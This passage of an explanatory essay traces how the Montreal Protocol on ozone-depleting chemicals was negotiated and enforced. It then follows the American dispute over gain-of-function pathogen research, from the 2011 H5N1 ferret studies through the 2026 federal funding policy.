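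Negotiations on actual limits opened in December 1986. A month earlier, the US State Department had set out its aim of a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 percent. The European Community, whose most reluctant members were Britain and France, wanted little more than a cap. In February 1987 the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang, who chaired the talks, told the *New York Times* that the largest feasible cut over the next decade was 10 to 20 percent.

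Several events raised that figure within seven months. In April modellers met in Würzburg, West Germany, to run the same scenarios through their different models, and found that even a freeze would probably not prevent a loss of ozone. Senators introduced bills threatening trade restrictions on countries without controls, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told Congress that the bills had helped him. Members of Reagan's cabinet tried to weaken the American position, but the president overruled them in June. The European position came from a committee of the previous, current and next holders of the Community's rotating chair, and by luck Britain's turn on it ended in July. Haas notes that without Britain the committee could support stricter controls, though Britain could still block them in the full council of members.

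On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It covered five CFCs and froze the use of halons, related gases that contain bromine and put out fires. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and members had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The deepest cut, 50 percent, was a political compromise between the American and European positions, not a safe level calculated with models.

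### What scientists knew when governments signed

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had agreed on what caused the ozone hole. Popular accounts often get this order wrong, saying that the hole proved Molina and Rowland right and that governments then acted.

In 1986 there were three competing theories of the ozone loss. The first was that changes in the winds were bringing up air that contained little ozone. The second was that nitrogen compounds, which form in the upper atmosphere when the sun is very active, were destroying the ozone. The third was that chlorine was responsible, but the two-reaction cycle needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce low in the polar stratosphere at the end of winter. Susan Solomon of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and her colleagues suggested that reactions on the particles of icy clouds could free chlorine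 from the stable compounds that normally hold it. Once the sun returned, pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules could destroy ozone without loose oxygen atoms.

In 1986 Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica that found unusually high levels of active chlorine. The decisive measurements came a year later, when NASA flew aircraft into the hole from southern Chile. On the day the Montreal Protocol was signed, instruments on one flight recorded chlorine monoxide rising steeply exactly where ozone fell. NASA announced its first results two weeks later, on 30 September. In October Michael McElroy, a Harvard chemist, told Congress there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial chlorine was largely responsible for the hole.

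The negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of their calculations because nobody could explain it. They relied on the older theory of gradual, worldwide loss. By 1987, thirteen years of laboratory work supported that theory, but there was still no clear measurement of damage outside Antarctica. The hole must have been on the negotiators' minds, and it drew public and press attention, but nobody can say how many percentage points it added to the agreed cut. Grundmann cites the Protocol as prudent action under uncertainty and adds that the American spray-can ban also rested on disputed model calculations.

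### From a cut to a ban

DuPont had begun to change its position in 1986, when it said it would support international rules that capped the growth of CFC emissions. In Falkner's words, this "single-handedly destroyed" the industry's united front. But a cap on growth fell far short of a ban. In February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise to stop production. Richard Heckert, the chairman, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions.

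On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than a hundred scientists organised by NASA, reported that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. It also found that ozone had declined by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969 over the northern latitudes where most people in the United States and Europe live. DuPont's principal adviser on CFC science, Mack McFarland, had taken part in the panel's work and briefed the company's executives. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

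The head of the EPA called for a total ban on CFCs in September 1988, and the twelve members of the European Community agreed on one in March 1989. The parties to the Protocol then tightened its rules twice.

| Date | Rule | Limits on CFCs in industrialised countries |
|---|---|---|
| March 1978 | US regulations | Ban on nearly all uses in spray cans |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | None |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Freeze at the 1986 level from mid-1989, a 20 percent cut from mid-1993 and a 50 percent cut from mid-1998 |
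| June 1990 | London revisions | 50 percent cut by 1995, 85 percent by 1997, complete phase-out by 2000 |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen revisions | 75 percent cut by 1994, complete phase-out by 1996 |

The London meeting also added other chemicals, including the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The Copenhagen meeting added the pesticide methyl bromide and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which companies were selling as substitutes for CFCs and which also damage ozone, though less.

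### Scholars' explanations for the treaty

Haas based his account on more than 35 interviews and made the ozone case a leading example of his theory of epistemic communities. He argued that atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials gathered the evidence, passed it to governments and companies, and shaped the timing and strictness of the rules. They worked across borders and inside bodies such as NASA, the EPA and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). He thought their greatest achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, which changed the choices facing everyone else. One scientist with an environmental group told him that opponents of regulation were like "Martians", with different values, which suggests that members of the epistemic community identified strongly with one another.

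The American position of November 1986 fits this account well. It came from officials who knew the science, and it went much further than the position of countries where scientists had fewer allies in government. But Haas's community included diplomats and regulators as well as researchers, and if every official who wanted controls counts as a member, the theory can hardly be disproved. Grundmann also denies that an epistemic community in the strict sense existed before the mid-1980s. Robert Watson, then at NASA, had counted six reports on ozone from different bodies, and he told Grundmann that industry and others were focusing more on the differences between the studies than on what they had in common.

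Karen Litfin, a political scientist, argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that facts do not determine policy by themselves and that their influence depended on how people framed them. "Knowledge brokers", often officials with some scientific training, translated research into terms that politicians could use. For example, the EPA told politicians how many additional cases of skin cancer to expect over a century if CFC use kept growing. The projections depended heavily on assumptions. According to Haas's own notes, the projected harm to health was 90 percent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent. Officials also pointed out that holding the amount of CFCs in the air steady would take an immediate cut of about 85 percent, which made a freeze look inadequate. These calculations were all defensible, but somebody had to choose them, and European officials who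 looked at the same models over a shorter period found little cause for alarm. It is difficult to test how much the framing mattered on its own. The EPA had tried and failed to get wider controls in 1980, and Litfin herself thought that the discovery of the ozone hole had made precautionary arguments easier to accept.

Grundmann gives most of the credit to Rowland and other outspoken scientists, and to the network they formed with campaigners, officials and journalists. He argues that they won the public's trust, which he calls the scarcest resource in such disputes, and that consensus reports mostly justified decisions after they were made. The United States sent scientists abroad to make the case, and American environmentalists were so active in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. Grundmann cites press coverage as evidence that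 public attention mattered, counting eight articles in the *New York Times* in the weeks before the signing and only two reports in the German press.

The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than it looks. West Germany, whose newspapers hardly covered the talks, was already aiming to eliminate CFCs by 2000, according to a *Nature* headline of May 1987. British campaigners got television interviews and questions in Parliament, but their government remained reluctant until 1988. Advocacy also failed to prevent the years of inaction after 1978, when Rowland was as outspoken as ever. The evidence changed in 1985, giving him credibility he had not been able to win by argument.

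In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, distinguished research from authoritative assessment. Research on CFCs had been plentiful for years, but each side could pick the studies it liked. Watson then persuaded the international bodies to produce a single report, written by about 150 scientists and published in 1986. After that, opponents could still argue about costs but found it much harder to dispute the basic science. Parson gave equal weight to what happened after the signing, when experts from the industries that used CFCs sat on technical panels and kept finding that cuts were easier than expected. In 1989 the panels concluded that industry could eliminate at least 95 percent of CFC use by 2000.

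DuPont's conduct in March 1988 is the best test of this view, because the company resisted a direct political appeal early in the month and gave way nine days after an assessment that its own scientist had helped write. The 1986 assessment also preceded DuPont's first concession and the American negotiating aims. Neither fact rules out other causes. By then DuPont faced a signed treaty that would halve its market, so the 1988 assessment changed the company's mind about a business that was already shrinking.

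Falkner and others who stress the role of business argue that the chemical industry's interests explain more. DuPont was stronger than its rivals in research, and substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. Many observers suspected in 1986 that DuPont was gambling on such restrictions. Falkner adds that governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, which gave the companies what he calls technological power, the ability to determine what politicians believed was feasible.

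DuPont did revive its research in 1986, before the treaty existed, and spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. But at the time of the first shift, the company had no substitute ready for refrigerators, and commercial production of the leading candidate was still years away. The prospect of regulation set off the search for substitutes, and the expectation of finding them made regulation possible. Heckert's letter is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because a firm using the treaty to create a new market would not have opposed deeper cuts in 1988.

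Industry's influence is much clearer after 1987. DuPont and the French firm Atochem invested in HCFCs, while the British firm ICI moved more quickly to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. The United States soon defended HCFCs, while most European governments, which had been the reluctant side before Montreal, wanted to phase them out early. Producers rushed to expand HCFC production even though scientists warned in 1988 that the main HCFC might soon be unacceptable. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them as well.

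The accounts differ partly because they explain different things. Companies' choices explain a good deal about which substitutes replaced CFCs and how fast the phase-out went. American pressure and European politics did more than any finding to determine the size of the 1987 cut. But none of this would have happened without the scientists, because no one can see or smell the damage that CFCs do, and neither the industry nor any government was looking for it. If Molina and Rowland had not published, the British team would still have found the hole, because it had measured Antarctic ozone since the 1950s for other reasons. But chemists would have had no suspected cause to start from, and Solomon and her colleagues could not have drawn on a decade of work on chlorine. A treaty would probably have come years later, after more CFCs had gone into the air.

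### Scientists inside the treaty

The Protocol requires its parties to review the rules at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments. According to Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, the strategy was to start small and strengthen the rules as knowledge improved. This is the reverse of the path that gene-splicing rules took, which started strict and became looser. Three panels advise the parties:

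- the Scientific Assessment Panel, on the state of the ozone layer and the atmosphere;
- the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, on the harm that extra ultraviolet radiation does;
- the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, on substitutes and their costs, with committees for particular industries.

The treaty also gives the parties a quick way to act on the advice. They can tighten limits on a chemical the Protocol already covers by making an adjustment. If they cannot reach consensus, they can vote, and the result binds every member, including those that voted against it. To add a new chemical they need an amendment, which each country must ratify. The phase-out dates for the main CFCs set in London and Copenhagen were adjustments, although people usually speak of the London and Copenhagen amendments.

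The scientific assessments go through several drafts and rounds of outside review before the authors meet to agree on a summary. They met in Geneva in July for the 2026 edition. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) now includes the 55-page executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

Unlike Rowland, panel members do not campaign. At a meeting in July 2026 Ashley Woodcock, who speaks for the technology panel, stressed that its advice was always "policy-neutral", according to a report by the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that runs the treaty. Many of the panel's experts come from companies with a stake in its advice, which limits that neutrality but also makes their knowledge valuable. The system worked less well when the industry wanted to keep a chemical. Farm businesses, backed by the American, Canadian and Australian governments,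 delayed the end of methyl bromide, and Canan and colleagues describe the dispute as a threat to the treaty's scientific basis.

### The unreported CFC-11

The Protocol relies on countries to report their own production, and it has no inspectors. But CFCs last for decades and spread through the whole atmosphere, so a few remote stations can track whether the total is falling as it should. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable check, since a secret stock of germs leaves no trace in the air.

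In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, had slowed by half since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, yet the team calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. The simplest explanation was illegal production. Differences in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres, and between stations, suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

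That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published interviews in which Chinese foam companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Studies published in 2021 showed that by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase.

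Scientists thus helped to enforce a rule as well as create it, without any legal power. They were also lucky that part of the increase came from a place within range of existing stations. They could not locate the rest because most other regions had no station close enough, and this weakness remains. The Ozone Secretariat reported that when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them. They also considered the continuing gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, and the larger amounts that scientists infer from measurements of the air. They encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. In September the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according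 to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### The recovery of the ozone layer

By the Ozone Secretariat's count, the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of the chemicals that the original rules and their revisions were meant to eliminate. Because CFCs last so long, the ozone layer is recovering far more slowly than production fell. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that if countries kept to their policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

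The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, averaging 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and said that recovery was still on track for later this century. The 2026 hole would have been between one and two million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the chemicals from that of the weather. They looked in the satellite record for the pattern of change, by altitude and month, that falling chlorine should produce, and found it.

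The Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 percent would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these uses are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), such leaks and space debris could delay it by up to a decade. The exemption was on the parties' agenda in November 2025, but they postponed a decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

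## Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, such as adapting flu strains to grow well in the eggs that vaccine makers use. The dispute is about a small number of experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily among people or harm them more. Supporters think these experiments help to show which viruses in nature could cause a pandemic, while opponents fear that a laboratory accident could start one.

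Specialists in infectious disease have argued about gain-of-function experiments since 2011 and are still divided, whereas few chemists still doubted the danger of CFCs by 1988, after more than a decade of argument. Since 2011 the American government, which pays for much of the gain-of-function work, has reviewed it, paused it, resumed reviewing it and, in 2026, announced a ban on funding the most dangerous kinds.

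### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams made altered versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH had paid for both studies, partly to learn whether H5N1 could ever cause a human pandemic.

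Before *Science* and *Nature* printed the papers, the government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

In 1939 Szilard's friends planned to circulate secret manuscripts among trusted laboratories, but in 2012 American officials found no workable way to publish the flu papers in part and give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. In February a World Health Organization meeting of mostly flu specialists recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay. When the board met again in March, it had to choose between full publication and none. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, the officials who argued for publication included Francis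 Collins, then the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research. The board backed a revised version of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared that year.

Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, told the magazine that he had found the public health argument for publishing compelling. Another member, Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. The reversal had other possible explanations, since the researchers had clarified their papers and the compromise had collapsed. But NIH had paid for the experiments and ran the panel that judged them, so suspicion was hard to avoid.

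### The researchers' own halt

In January 2012, between the board's two decisions, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that for 60 days they would stop trying to make H5N1 more transmissible. The halt lasted a year. Few laboratories could do the work and many of their leaders had signed, so the group had the same kind of control over it that Berg's colleagues had over gene splicing in 1974.

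But Berg's committee had not known whether gene splicing was dangerous and wanted time to find out, whereas the flu researchers believed their work was safe. According to *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea 2014), a briefing for Congress, they maintained that they had followed all the necessary safety measures. The researchers stopped to explain the benefits of their work and let governments discuss the rules. In January 2013 they declared these aims met and lifted the halt, although laboratories with American funding had to wait for the government to set its conditions. They had given up a few experiments for a year and had not written a safety scheme like Asilomar's.

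The government instead wrote its own rules in March 2012, telling agencies to review "dual use research of concern", or research that could do serious harm if misused. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Scientists had drawn up the list of experiments over the previous decade, first in a National Academies report and then on the biosecurity board. In 2026 the government reused that list almost word for word to define what it would refuse to fund.

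### Accidents and rival statements

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, came to doubt the experiments while preparing a lecture on a drug-resistant flu virus that had spread around the world. In earlier laboratory studies, one of its mutations had crippled a common flu strain, but as that strain evolved in nature, the same mutation became an advantage. Lipsitch concluded that a mutation can have different effects in different strains, so laboratory results might mislead the officials who watch for dangerous viruses. Kawaoka disagreed, saying the ferret studies had already shown that countries should keep stockpiles of bird flu vaccine.

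Several accidents at federal laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. In June, dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax. On 1 July, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storeroom on the NIH campus. It then emerged that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus to another laboratory.

Lipsitch had already helped organise a meeting of about 20 people, mostly academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that July. By coincidence, the longest-serving members of the biosecurity board had just received emails dismissing them. One of them, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, was at the meeting, and reporters called to ask what had happened. He told Undark that there was a "huge luck element" in the attention the meeting received.

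Some participants wanted to demand a moratorium, while others thought that would be hostile to experiments in general. The group, which became known as the Cambridge Working Group, settled on a two-paragraph statement. It asked for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits, including a comparison with safer methods. It also proposed a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point.

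Many virologists took this as an accusation. On a podcast sponsored by the American Society for Microbiology, one host wondered whether the group was "McCarthy-like". Another, Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University, argued that nobody can tell scientists what to work on because nobody knows where the next good result will come from. He helped launch a rival statement, Scientists for Science, which expressed confidence in existing safety standards and called for open debate. Each statement gathered hundreds of signatures, so officials could cite scientific support for either side.

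### The funding pause of October 2014

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal money for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. The pause covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). Studies of natural viruses could continue unless the tests were likely to have that effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

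The pause was a condition on funding, and it was weaker for work already under way. Contractors had to stop, but the government could only ask scientists with existing grants to do so, according to a question-and-answer document that the U.S. Government (2014) issued in November. NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that seven of them later received exemptions. Shea compares the 18 grants and contracts, held by at least 14 institutions, with the 1,008 grants that the main funding institute issued in 2013.

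The pause also affected some scientists whose work was not dangerous. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to suspend all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu, and suspects that reviewers misunderstood it. In 2017 biosafety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought the police to Seema Lakdawala's laboratory to confiscate weakened bird flu viruses, and the FBI called her soon afterwards. She hired a lawyer. She says the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses weren't dangerous, while the university says it followed the proper procedures.

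The government attributed the pause to the laboratory accidents of 2014. The accidents explain the timing, but none of them involved a gain-of-function experiment, and the obvious response to finding forgotten smallpox samples is to search the freezers. Officials singled out gain-of-function experiments because scientists had been arguing about them since 2011. The review that came with the pause also closely matched what the Cambridge Working Group had requested three months earlier, including the comparison with safer methods. This is good evidence that scientists influenced what the rule covered, though the White House had been considering the problem since the ferret studies and might have chosen the same target without the scientists' influence.

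### Two estimates of the same risk

Both sides now needed to say how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic. In December 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published an estimate in the journal *mBio*. Their unit was the laboratory-year, which is one laboratory working for one year, and they multiplied two probabilities:

- the chance that a worker catches the virus in the course of a laboratory-year;
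- the chance that such an infection spreads around the world.

They estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from American records for 2004 to 2010, which showed four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years at the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. For the chance that an infection would spread widely, they used models of how flu spreads, which gave estimates from 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory per year. An alternative calculation, based on infections per worker at NIH's own laboratories, gave 0.05 to 0.6 percent per full-time worker per year.

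They then multiplied by the number of people a flu pandemic might kill, and got between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average, since in almost every year nobody would die and in a very rare one many millions might. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how deadly the escaped virus would be.

Fouchier replied in the same journal a few weeks later. He calculated that his own laboratory's work would lead to a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That is about a 3 in 100 billion chance each year, 3 million to 30 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. Even if the escaped virus killed 1.4 billion people, Fouchier's figure would imply about one expected death every 24 years.

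The two sides first disagreed about which laboratories' accident records to use. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a laboratory working on altered flu viruses would have accidents about as often as the average American laboratory at the same containment level. Fouchier objected that his laboratory was much safer. His objection had some merit, because none of the infections in the American records involved a virus, and his staff worked in a specially built facility with sealed cabinets and breathing equipment.

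They also disagreed about how much safety measures reduce risk in combination. Fouchier lowered his risk estimate for each additional precaution, including vaccinating staff, treating anyone exposed with antiviral drugs and isolating them. He multiplied these reductions together. Seven precautions that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it by a factor of ten million if they fail independently. But one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. For example, a worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't take the drugs or go into isolation. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the data did not support reductions as large as Fouchier's.

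Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that an altered virus would spread among people about as well as ordinary pandemic flu. Nobody knew whether a virus that spread among ferrets would do so, and testing it on people would have been unethical.

The Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate was the better guide for a funding rule, because such a rule covers every laboratory, not only the best. It was also based on actual infections, though only four. Fouchier's figure is too low to believe even for his own laboratory. Even a one-in-a-million chance that he had overlooked some way for the virus to escape could matter far more than everything in his calculation.

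An official who couldn't judge the virology would have seen two qualified scientists publish estimates in the same journal that implied opposite policies. By the higher estimate, hardly any experiment could be worth the risk, and by the lower one, no regulation was necessary. Officials had no obvious reason to believe one scientist over the other, which weakened the authority of both as experts. Each man's position also matched his interests. Fouchier was defending his own experiments, while Lipsitch did not do such work and would have lost nothing from a ban. Robert Pollack had admitted that he, too, had nothing to lose when he objected to Berg's plans in 1971.

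The government hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to settle the question. Its report of more than a thousand pages gave no overall probability of a pandemic because records of laboratory accidents were too poor to support one. Instead, it compared altered viruses with natural ones and found that only a few kinds of alteration would create a virus riskier than the worst known flu strains. Nobody had convincingly quantified the benefits either, so agreement about the risk would not have settled the dispute.

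### The 2017 review framework

The biosecurity board concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance on that basis in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a detailed framework that December. NIH lifted the pause at the same time, after more than three years, although officials had planned for it to last less than one.

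Under the framework, a committee in the department weighed the risks and benefits of a proposal before NIH could fund it. The committee reviewed only work on pathogens that were likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause severe disease, and that researchers had altered to spread more easily or do more harm. NIH decided which proposals to send to it. In the first five years the committee reviewed three projects, including Fouchier's and Kawaoka's H5N1 programmes. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of American biosafety policy, took the small number as proof that NIH was not referring projects. Defenders could answer that very few projects met the definition. Outsiders had little way to tell who was right, because the committee's members were anonymous and it met in private.

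One scientist, who asked Undark for anonymity, described going through the process. In February 2022 the scientist's team applied to use a weakened strain of the COVID-19 virus to study why certain natural mutations helped the virus spread. NIH's reviewers thought the proposal worth funding but sent it to the committee, which provided no template for the documents it wanted. In July 2024 the committee rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

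Scientists had most of the influence over this framework. The rule used the advisory board's narrow definition, and the virologists who had opposed the Cambridge statement got back most of the freedom they wanted. But the framework depended on trust in NIH, and that trust was lost during the pandemic.

### COVID-19 and the politics of oversight

The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The institute had studied coronaviruses with NIH money received through EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit. NIH had decided that this research did not need the special review. The origin of the pandemic remains disputed. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, told Undark that a laboratory leak was plausible but not probable, given the evidence that the virus came from animals. Other scientists consider a leak likely.

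Policy changed even though that question was unanswered. Early in 2020 Fauci and Collins took part in private discussions in which participants acknowledged that a leak was possible. When a lawsuit forced the release of the records more than a year later, many people concluded that scientific leaders had been hiding something. Republican members of Congress introduced bills to stop funding gain-of-function research, and Florida passed a ban in 2023. Democrats became critical too. In May 2024 the Biden administration suspended EcoHealth's grants after a congressional inquiry found that the group had not met its reporting requirements.

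The dispute among scientists became harsher. In 2023 dozens of virologists wrote in the *Journal of Virology* that congressional hearings could feed an "anti-science, fear-based movement". That year Ebright and Bryce Nickels, also of Rutgers, helped launch Biosafety Now, a campaign group with more than 20 scientists and policy experts among its leaders and advisers. Nickels complained that insiders had for years written the rules to avoid hindering research. Lipsitch, once the field's best-known critic, now looked moderate by comparison.

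Officials were also reconsidering the rules. The department reconvened the biosecurity board in 2022, and government auditors criticised the framework. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of NIH, describes both. The board recommended covering more pathogens, and in May 2024 the White House issued a new policy that merged the earlier ones. It created one category for dual use research and another for pathogens that researchers might make more capable of causing a pandemic. It also required outside review for more kinds of experiment. Several scientists called the policy a step in the right direction, though Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist who had drafted the Cambridge statement in 2014, warned that it was "like smoke" compared with a law.

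Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told a Senate committee in 2024 that each of these policies had been a reaction to the threat people perceived at the time. She also argued that officials had spent years on each one and that the American system was arguably the most rigorous in the world (Wolinetz 2024). The 2024 policy fits her account of how these policies came about. Public anger over COVID-19 put the subject back on the agenda, and the advisory board supplied much of the content.

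### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In June NIH announced that it would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend all others. It halted 40 projects. About half were on tuberculosis, which scientists do not usually consider a likely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Others studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses, without using a pathogen directly.

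The replacement policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that aims to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could do serious harm to society:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror-image organisms;
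2. weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making an agent resistant to treatments or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

These are the seven kinds of experiment from 2012, but in 2012 the list determined which projects needed a review.

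| Rule | Organisms covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual use policy | 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Agencies review the work and reduce its risks |
| 2014 funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No new federal money until a new policy exists |
| 2017 framework | Pathogens likely to cause a severe pandemic | A committee weighs risks against benefits |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | No federal money for the seven outcomes, and outside review of borderline cases |

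Borderline projects, which "could potentially" lead to one of the banned outcomes, go to a single independent board. The board checks that they do not fall under the ban and advises the agency, within 90 days if possible. The scientists must submit a plan for preventing these outcomes. An agency can request a faster review in a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security, if the benefits exceed the risks.

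Scientists must certify in writing whether their research falls into either category, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Anyone whose work unexpectedly falls into one must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years. An institution that takes no federal money can carry on regardless, as it can under the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, but the government warns that ignoring the policy may affect its chances of getting funds later. Work done purely on computers is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

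COVID-19 politics best explains this step. The executive order replaced a policy that scientific advisers had shaped and that had not yet started, and the new rules restrict research in foreign countries much more than any earlier version did. Still, politicians took the category they banned from scientists' debate of 2011 to 2014, and the definitions from the scientists' old list. The administration also had its own scientists, led by NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, a physician and health economist.

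### Complaints about the wording

The administration presents the policy as a simplification. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, calls it "a single, clear standard". In *The Wall Street Journal*, Bhattacharya described it as an end to agencies evaluating their own work.

That was a fair criticism of the old framework. The new board's membership will be public, and auditors can check scientists' written declarations. But the funding agencies set up the board, and its members can include government officials, so it will be less independent than its name suggests.

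Lipsitch, who has wanted tighter rules for more than a decade, told *Science* that the policy could be too lax or too strict because it is unclear how officials will apply it. (A Chinese translation of the story appears in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026.) The policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but allows, after review, research that "could potentially" produce the same outcome, and it doesn't quantify either phrase. The 2014 estimates showed how widely two experts can differ on that kind of judgement. The deadlines are also inconsistent, since one part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180.

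Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, pointed out in the same story that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results. She thinks the policy will discourage infectious disease research as a whole. The penalties make this more likely. A scientist can lose funding for failing to recognise an unexpected result as dangerous, so an experienced virologist may decide to study something else.

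The American Society for Microbiology said that the banned categories were so broad that ending the work would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Many of the affected scientists are members of the society, so it has an obvious interest in their funding, but the halted tuberculosis and antibody projects give its complaint some support.

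Opinion among people who deal with infections in hospitals was also mixed. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026), one consultant praised the emphasis on careful oversight and transparency. Another, Brenna Doran, asked what gap the new board would fill and who would choose its members.

### Waiting for the rules to start

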